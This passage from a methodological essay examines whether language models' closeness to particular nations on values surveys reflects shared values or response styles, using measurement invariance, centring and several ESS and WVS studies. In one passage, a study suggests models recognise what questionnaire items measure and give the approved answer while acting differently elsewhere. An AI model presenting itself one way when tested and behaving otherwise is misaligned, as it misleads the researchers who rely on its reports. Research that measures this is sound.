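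A single model can rate vignettes as easily as a person can, so the simple correction doesn't need a sample. But it assumes that the model rates itself and the vignettes by the same standard, which is doubtful. Rating Anna's view is a reading task, whereas the model's answer about its own view may reflect training to stay neutral on abortion. If a model places Anna at 2 and Boris at 9 but answers 5 for itself, the 5 doesn't come from a general habit of compressing the scale. Vignettes could therefore help explain a middling answer even where they can't correct it. The map's items come without vignettes, so a researcher would need new interviews in every country to get human ratings.

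### Ranking and forced choice

Respondents can also rank the options or choose between them instead of rating them. Shifting all of a respondent's ratings equally, or stretching them by the same positive factor, doesn't change their order, so neither style can affect a ranking. In the worked example, the model and country A both put items 1–3 above items 4–6, and country C does the reverse. The cultural map already includes one such item, the post-materialist index, in which respondents choose among four goals.

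Rankings have the same weakness as centred scores. They show which goals a respondent prefers to others, but not whether any of them matters much. Ranking goals makes sense when they compete for attention or money, but it makes little sense to rank the importance of God against the justifiability of abortion.

Models' preferences for certain labels or list positions can still affect a ranking. Meyer and colleagues explain that when a model chooses between gambles, the risky one must sometimes be option A and sometimes option B. Otherwise, a preference for a letter looks like a taste for risk. If a model is ranking four goals, a researcher could present them in all 24 possible orders and average the results.

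Khan and colleagues' test of how GPT-4o values human lives suggests that forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference it doesn't have. In a ranking of countries, those answers would count as the model's values.

### Measurement invariance

All of these corrections try to meet a wider requirement, measurement invariance: the questionnaire must measure the same thing on the same scale in every group. Researchers usually test it with a factor model. For person $i$ in country $g$, the answer to item $j$ is

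$$x_{ijg} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_{ig} + \varepsilon_{ijg}$$

where $\eta$ is the person's position on the value. The intercept $\tau$ is the answer expected from someone at zero on it. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which introduces the subject for political scientists, describes three levels.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
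|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the value | Whether people's answers have the same basic structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings $\lambda$ | Relationships between values and other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts $\tau$ | Countries' averages |

Researchers add these restrictions one at a time and check whether each makes the statistical model fit the data much worse. Under a common rule, they reject a restriction if the comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, falls by more than 0.01 and other measures also worsen. Some methodologists allow a fall of 0.02 when comparing more than ten countries.

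Passing the test doesn't rule out a response style. Suppose all the items are forward-keyed with equal loadings, and people in one country add half a point to every answer. The factor model can fit these answers equally well by giving the country a higher average on the value, so the data would pass even the scalar test although that average is wrong. The test can detect a shared style only if it affects some items differently from others, which is another reason to include reverse-keyed items.

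When the scalar test fails, researchers can still compare averages under weaker conditions. Partial invariance requires at least half of a value's items to work the same way everywhere. A Bayesian method allows small differences in all the loadings and intercepts. A third method, alignment optimisation (unrelated to AI alignment), estimates countries' averages while tolerating some differences in how items work. In data on 60 countries from the sixth round of the WVS, it gave reasonably precise averages for people's liberal ideas of democracy, although the standard tests had ruled out accurate comparison.

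Researchers can't run such a test on a single model, because one answer per item gives no loadings. They can test many models as a group, but Meyer and colleagues' results suggest that the group would fail at the configural level. The models differed mainly in response bias, not in the traits that the personality test measures in people. The paper also cites research in which the factors in models' answers differed from those in people's.

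### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the WVS value orientations and, according to Wightman and colleagues, found neither configural nor metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Rudnev (2016) reports in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* that he and Hermann Dülmer had earlier tried much the same test, but their models produced no solution because the countries differed so much.

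If Alemán and Woods are right, rankings of countries by their distance from a model are least reliable for the countries farthest from it. The survey items probably form the expected pattern in Finland, which is close to GPT-4o. Jordan is far from GPT-4o, and that distance may reflect differences in what the items measure as well as differences in values.

Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, the political scientists who gave the map its name, rejected this way of judging a survey. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they argued that the best evidence for a measure is its link with things outside the questionnaire. Their example was emancipative values, a measure of support for freedom and equal opportunities. Its items may not correlate among individuals within a country, but its national averages can still correlate strongly with other national characteristics. In a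 reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that researchers who insist on internal coherence often discard measures with important external links.

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argued in *Non-Invariance?* that answers on a closed scale have little room to vary when a country's average is near one end, and that this alone can change how items correlate. On a scale from 1 to 10 with an average of $\mu$, the variance can't exceed $(\mu-1)(10-\mu)$. The limit is 20.25 for a country that averages 5.5 and 4.25 for one that averages 1.5. The factor loadings could therefore differ between the two countries even if people in both understood the questions the same way.

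Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that several of these arguments were conceptually and statistically wrong, and that ignoring invariance can distort conclusions. One disagreement is about how survey items relate to the value being measured. If answers are symptoms of an underlying value, they should correlate, and it is a warning sign if they don't. If the items instead define the measure, as owning a car and owning a house might define an index of wealth, they needn't correlate. Welzel and colleagues took the second view, and argued in *Against the Mainstream* that differences in countries' averages on closed scales produce non-invariance as an arithmetic artefact.

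Even if Welzel and his colleagues are right about nations, their defence doesn't extend to a model's position. Researchers can validate a national average by showing that it predicts, for example, how democratic a country is, but a model has no political institutions to predict. The nearest equivalent would be a link between its survey answers and its behaviour in other tasks, and the evidence on that is mixed. Meyer and colleagues cite research in which models' self-reported traits correlated only weakly with their behaviour, while Rahman and colleagues cite work in which a Western skew in models' values did predict behaviour.

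The PVQ has done better than the WVS in these tests, at least within Europe. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier work on the ESS in which metric invariance held only after researchers merged some neighbouring values, reducing Schwartz's ten to seven, and scalar invariance failed. By the usual standard, researchers can therefore compare how values relate to education or age across countries, but not how highly countries rate the values on average. Most closeness scores compare these average ratings, so switching from the WVS to the ESS reduces the problem without solving it.

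### Matching the correction to the closeness measure

Whether a correction helps depends on which differences the closeness measure counts. Of the three parts of the mean squared difference, centring removes the gap between the two averages. If the researcher standardises both the model's profile and the country's average profile, the gap between the two spreads disappears as well and the total becomes

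$$\frac1n\sum_q (z_{m,q}-z_{c,q})^2 = 2(1-r)$$

Ranking countries by this distance is therefore the same as ranking them by correlation, so reporting both is only one comparison.

| Measure | Suitable correction | Main cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute, Euclidean or squared distance | Centre within each format, and report standardised results separately | Centring loses overall endorsement, and standardising also loses strength of conviction |
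| Correlation across items | Put scales on a common range, and centre agreement items before flipping reverse-keyed ones | Unstable when a model's answers barely vary |
| Wightman and colleagues' score | Centre each person and the model over the same items | The score needs a new divisor |
| Wasserstein distance | Centre each respondent, then compare the distributions | Extreme and midpoint responding remain |
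| Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler | Compare the parts of a response tree | Centred answers no longer fall on shared options |
| Position on the map | Correct people's answers and the model's, then build a new map | Too few items of each format to estimate a style |

Wightman and colleagues' score needs a new divisor because centring widens the possible gap between two respondents. Suppose that, on ten five-point items, a person answers 5 to the first and 1 to the rest, while a model answers 1 to the first and 5 to the rest. Their centred answers to the first item are +3.6 and -3.6, a gap of 7.2. If the divisor were still five, the number of options, the score for that item would be 1 - 7.2/5 = -0.44, although the measure should never fall below zero.

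The map is the hardest case to correct. Its ten items have seven formats, so averaging a respondent's answers would combine ratings of God's importance with a yes-or-no question about trust. Correcting only the model's answers would also be a mistake, because the countries' published positions come from uncorrected answers. A researcher would have to estimate response styles from other questions in the same surveys, correct each person's answers, and rerun the principal component analysis before placing the model.

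## What direct tests show about models' closeness to nations

If models are close to certain nations because they share values, the ranking of countries by closeness should hold after a correction for response style and reappear on tasks without rating scales. If they are close because they use rating scales in similar ways, the ranking should follow how mild or extreme each country's answers are. It should also resemble the ranking for a synthetic respondent who always chooses the midpoint, since that respondent is closest to the countries whose answers stay nearest the middle.

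These predictions overlap. In studies that include many poor countries, people in richer ones tend to give milder answers, and they also tend to hold more liberal views on sex and religion. A model that chose every answer for its content could therefore still rank countries much as a midpoint respondent does. A simple regression across countries would help to separate the two:

$$A_c = \alpha + \beta B_c + u_c$$

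Here $A_c$ is country $c$'s alignment with the model, $B_c$ is its alignment with the midpoint respondent, and $u_c$ is the closeness to the model that mild answers don't predict. If mild answers fully explained that closeness, $u_c$ would be close to zero for every country. The regression is a strict test of the view that closeness reflects shared values, because it would count strong convictions as response style.

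### Ten models and 30 countries

Wightman and colleagues came closest to a direct test by comparing ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral with 50,116 ESS respondents in 30 countries. Their alignment score is 1 when a person and a model give identical answers, and it falls as their answers diverge. Some models scored higher than others with nearly everyone, so they measured how far each country's average score was above or below each model's overall average, then averaged those deviations across the ten models.

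Alignment was highest in Scandinavian and central European countries and lowest in some Balkan and Baltic countries. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09, larger than the gap between groups on any social characteristic. The widest of those group gaps, 0.051, was between Protestants and both Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People who felt financially comfortable scored 0.039 higher than those who felt the most strain, and alignment also rose with education.

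Sweden might score higher only because more of its people are educated, secular and well off. To check this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 characteristics, including age, education, income and religion. Before reweighting, the standard deviation of the country averages was between 0.017 and 0.032, depending on the model. Reweighting lowered it by at most 0.0025 for any model. The countries were matched least closely on religious denomination.

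This result also bears on response style, although the researchers weren't testing for it. Older and less educated people acquiesce more, so giving every country a similar mix of ages and schooling should have removed the style differences due to those traits. It would not have removed a national habit that people share whatever their schooling, or the effect of a country's translation of the answer labels.

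### The two checks on response style

Wightman and colleagues also ran two checks for response style. In one, they plotted each respondent's alignment with a model against how extreme that person's answers were, and marked the country averages on the same plots. If a model favours the middle of the scale, its alignment should fall as answers become more extreme. They report distinct negative correlations for two of the ten models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large.

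In the other check, the researchers replaced the model with a synthetic midpoint respondent and calculated its alignment with each social group. The groups differed in how extreme their answers were, but the pattern didn't match the one the real models produced. They concluded that extremeness doesn't explain their core findings but may contribute to the results for some groups, especially with models that favour the middle.

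The second check is more useful for nations, but the paper applies it only to social groups such as generations and religions. It doesn't rank the 30 countries by their closeness to the midpoint respondent, so readers can't compare that ranking with the rankings for the models. The ESS data are public, and the comparison would need no new answers from any model.

The paper is also inconsistent about which models favour the middle. The main text names Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, but the appendix has Claude Opus 4.6 in place of 4.7. The table covers the questions that all ten models answered. The spread is the standard deviation of the 30 country averages before reweighting.

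| Model | Overall alignment | Spread between countries | Named as favouring the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.745 | 0.0205 | Main text |
| Mistral Large | 0.708 | 0.0168 | Both |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.703 | 0.0315 | Appendix |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.699 | 0.0261 | No |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.611 | 0.0234 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.608 | 0.0231 | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.591 | 0.0247 | No |
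| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 0.584 | 0.0295 | No |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.581 | 0.0249 | No |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning effort | 0.581 | 0.0296 | No |

The three models named in either place have the three highest overall scores, as a distance measure would produce. A respondent who always chose the midpoint would score about 0.75 by the published formula against people whose answers were spread evenly over the options, and one who answered at random would score about 0.67. Claude Opus 4.7's score of 0.745 is therefore not evidence that it shares Europeans' values, since a respondent without opinions might score as high.

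The six lowest scores are stranger, because random answers would probably have scored at least as well. Those models must often have chosen answers far from most people's. One possible reason is that 21 of the ESS questions are PVQ items, and a model might well answer "not like me at all" about someone who wants to be rich or likes to have a good time. It would then appear closest to the countries whose people are most reluctant to say such descriptions fit them. That reluctance could be a response style, a form of low acquiescence, which neither check would detect.

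The evidence against midpoint responding is better. If a preference for the middle had created the gaps between countries, the models with that preference should show the largest gaps. But the appendix names two such models, and Claude Opus 4.6 has the largest spread across countries of all ten models, while Mistral Large has the smallest. The three models named in either place average a spread of 0.023, compared with 0.026 for the other seven. Country of residence alone explained 27.8% of the variation in people's alignment with Claude Opus 4.6 and 7.3% with Mistral Large.

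Based on Villar's figures for national differences in scale use, a model that always chose the midpoint would show a spread of roughly 0.018 to 0.028 between countries, about as large as the spreads in the table. If it chose the midpoint on only half of the questions, this effect would be about half as large. Midpoint responding could therefore account for much of the spread only in a model that chose the midpoint on most questions.

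A comparison between question sets supports the same conclusion. For the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, country alone explained a much smaller share of the variation on the PVQ than on all the questions together. If response style drove the country differences, they should be at least as visible on the PVQ, because its items all use one six-point format and Smith and colleagues found large differences between cultural groups in how people use it. The full set adds subjects such as gay rights, gender equality, trust and European unification, on which Europeans disagree more along national lines.

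Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception. On the PVQ, country predicted people's alignment with this model much better than all the social characteristics combined. It is also one of the two models whose alignment fell with extremeness. Response style is more likely to have affected its country ranking than any other model's in this study.

Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions on gender equality and tolerance of gay people may explain why religious respondents score lower, since most of the models either refused to answer them or answered in favour of equal rights. The same questions could also explain the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria in the country ranking. Recalculating the ranking without them would show how much of the gap depends on these subjects.

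### What a European sample leaves out

Europe covers only part of the world's range of response styles. In Mõttus and colleagues' vignette study, most European samples gave more extreme responses than samples such as Japan's and less extreme ones than samples such as Senegal's. A difference in style too weak to change the order of European countries could still change the order of Japan and Senegal.

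Response styles outside Europe may also affect one end of a scale more than the other, which makes them harder to correct. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compared Chinese and English-speaking participants' ratings of how empathic various technologies seemed. The two groups rated the empathic examples similarly, but the Chinese participants rated the unempathic ones much higher. The paper connects this to earlier research in which Chinese respondents chose the rejecting end of a scale less often than British ones, while the groups did not differ at the affirming end. The study could not rule out a real cultural difference or an effect of recruiting the groups through different channels.

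On a values survey, a habit like this would raise people's ratings of things they reject and leave their ratings of things they endorse unchanged. Centring and standardisation would remove only part of this effect, because it is neither a constant shift nor an even stretch of the ratings.

### Value profiles after centring

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared seven open models with 37,398 ESS respondents on Schwartz's ten values, and corrected both groups' scores by centring them. The models answered both the 40-item and the 21-item PVQ.

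The models first answered without a persona and then as a man or a woman, someone aged 20 to 39 or over 80, someone right-wing or left-wing, and someone with or without a university education. With $c_v$ as the centred score on value $v$, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta_v^{\text{model}} = c_v^{\text{persona}} - c_v^{\text{default}},\qquad \Delta_v^{\text{people}} = c_v^{\text{group}} - c_v^{\text{everyone}}$$

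The cosine similarity between the two sets of ten shifts is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite. It averaged 0.60 over the eight personas on the longer questionnaire and 0.47 on the shorter one. On the longer one, it was highest for young adults (0.95) and people over 80 (0.89) and low for women (0.06) and graduates (0.10).

Acquiescence and extreme responding are unlikely to explain this agreement. Centring removes a constant tilt towards agreeing, and cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the shifts, so a stretch towards extreme answers makes no difference either, provided the persona doesn't change that stretch. However, the models did exaggerate, with an average shift, relative to the spread of the default profile, more than three times as large as the real difference between groups.

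The comparison provides little evidence of how close models are to particular nations. No persona named a country, and the human groups combined people from all 30 countries. More importantly, a ranking of countries by closeness to a model depends on the model's default profile, which the comparison subtracts. Two models could show the same shifts even if one's default profile was close to Sweden's and the other's was close to Bulgaria's. Researchers could use the same data for a more relevant test by comparing each model's centred default profile with the 30 centred national profiles.

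Song and colleagues also included a task without rating scales. It used 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, advice columns and online forums, with five possible replies to each question. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar each reply was to their own thinking, and these ratings linked some replies to particular values. The researchers scored a model higher on a value if it assigned higher probabilities to the replies linked to that value.

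On the reply task, the agreement with human groups disappeared. The average cosine similarity was -0.03, and the direction of the shifts matched in 40 of 80 cases, as expected by chance. The models' default profiles also differed from those on the questionnaires. The average rank correlation was 0.74 between the two questionnaires, but only about 0.3 between either questionnaire and the reply task. People's questionnaire profiles did help predict which replies they identified with.

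This is a problem for the view that models share the values of Western countries, because if they did, the resemblance should carry over to other tasks. Atari and colleagues did find a resemblance to Western Europeans without a rating scale, but their task measured how people group words. The reply task is closer to values, but the probability of a text depends on its length and wording as well as on the values it expresses. Adjusting for length gave similar results, but the researchers could not remove every difference in wording. They also didn't compare the models with countries on this task, so it is unknown whether the national ranking would hold.

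The researchers attribute the mismatch to questionnaire items making it obvious what they measure. Most of the models could easily tell which value a PVQ item was about, but could barely do so for the replies. A model that recognises an item about helping others can give the approved answer even if it would act differently elsewhere. When the researchers rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious, answers to items on the same trait became less consistent in all eight models on a personality test, and in five of the eight on the PVQ. Centring can't remove this kind of social desirability bias.

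An earlier comparison covered a wider range of cultures. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave a 57-item version of the PVQ to GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models. They ranked the 19 values it measures by centred score and correlated that ranking with the average ranking of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Agreement was highest when the prompt told the model to answer as someone who held a particular value.

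This tests whether models rank values in a human-like order, not which nation they resemble. People in most societies rank caring for those close to them near the top and dominance over others near the bottom. If a model had learned only this common order, its ranking would correlate well with those of nearly every country, and best with those of the most typical ones, much as Liu and colleagues' worldwide average did.

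To bring out national differences, a researcher could subtract the worldwide average for each value, $\bar c_v$, from both profiles before correlating them:

$$r_c = \mathrm{corr}\left(c_{m,v}-\bar c_v,\; c_{c,v}-\bar c_v\right)$$

This measures whether the model departs from the typical order of values in the same way as country $c$. Both profiles are already centred, so a constant tilt can't affect it, but a difference in stretch can.

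### When a model reads the scale backwards

How a prompt presents the scale can also reverse a ranking, even if the model represents each country accurately. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Wang (2026) had two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answer 42 ESS questions in the role of 685 real respondents from each of the 30 countries. He then compared the simulated country averages with the real ones for every question.

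With Qwen, the median correlation was 0.44, but the model ranked countries backwards on 11 questions. On one of them, whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the correlation was -0.82. The ESS scale for that question runs from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"). The prompt gave only the numbers, so a model that took a high number to mean agreement would give its highest answers for the most tolerant countries. Ten of the 11 reversed questions were among the 13 on which a higher number means less of what the question asks about.

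Wang tested this explanation on 22 of the questions by labeling the ends of the scale in words. When the scale had only numbers, adding the country's name to the prompt improved the ranking on ordinary questions and worsened it on those with reversed scales. When the ends were labeled, adding the name improved the ranking on every ordinary question and on eight of the ten reversed ones in the main analysis. Llama showed the same pattern.

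Misreading a scale can change which nation a model seems to resemble, though it isn't a response style, because its effect depends on how the survey numbers the answers. Suppose Swedes average 2 and Bulgarians 4 on whether same-sex couples should have the right to adopt, where 1 again means strong agreement. A model that strongly supports this right should answer 1, which is closer to Sweden's average. If it answers 5 by mistake, it will seem closer to Bulgaria. Wightman and colleagues named both ends of every scale in their prompts, so their ranking is less exposed to this error than rankings from studies that gave only numbers.

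The experiment's results also depend heavily on how closeness is measured. Wang correlated Qwen's simulated averages with the real ones across all 42 questions for each country, and the correlation was highest for Finland (0.91) and lowest for Bulgaria (0.69), which looks like the familiar Western pattern. But by average error on rescaled answers, the countries were much closer together, and several in Western Europe moved into the worse group. The correlations are high partly because the questions use scales of different lengths. When he pooled all the countries and questions, the correlation was 0.82, nearly twice the median for single questions, and the reversals did not show at all.

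Most of the models' success came from the country's name. Adding it to a profile with only gender, age and year of birth raised the median correlation from -0.03 to 0.52, and further personal details brought no consistent gain. The average of a country's regional neighbours, which requires no language model, did about as well at ranking countries and came far closer to their actual levels. Wang concludes that his data can't show whether the models drew on knowledge of survey results, online discussion, national stereotypes or "culturally specific scale use". A persona prompt that produces a good match with Sweden therefore doesn't show whether the model has learned what Swedes think or how they fill in questionnaires.

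### Worldwide rankings

Searches of recent preprints found no study that recomputed a worldwide ranking of countries after correcting people's answers for response style. The rankings by Atari and colleagues, Tao and colleagues, and others all used uncorrected answers. Nguyen and Ahmad tested their map for noise but not for response style.

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) removed part of the problem by changing how answers were coded. It used questions with clear positions for and against from the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study, which covers 92 countries. For each population, it calculated the share of people who answered on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint, then used correlation to compare populations with models. A 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale count equally, so a country's preference for end points no longer affects the comparison.

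Acquiescence still distorts the recorded share of supporters, because someone who habitually agrees and picks 4 counts as a supporter. Midpoint responding distorts it too. If 60% of a country favours a policy and a third of those people choose the middle option out of caution, the recorded share falls to 40%. Correlating support across topics would cancel this effect only if the habit lowered support by about the same amount on each topic.

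Correcting the models' response styles through the prompt seems unlikely to work. *Plausible but Not Valid* tested both an instruction to avoid biased use of the scale and examples of real people's answers, and neither closed the gap between the models' response styles and those of Lithuanian employees.

Spanio and colleagues have run the missing check in another field. Before they standardised ratings of AI-generated music, they calculated an acquiescence index and an extreme responding index for each participant and compared the indices between countries. Applying the same steps to worldwide survey data would require treating each question format separately. It would also require ranking countries by their closeness to the midpoint respondent, which has no opinions.
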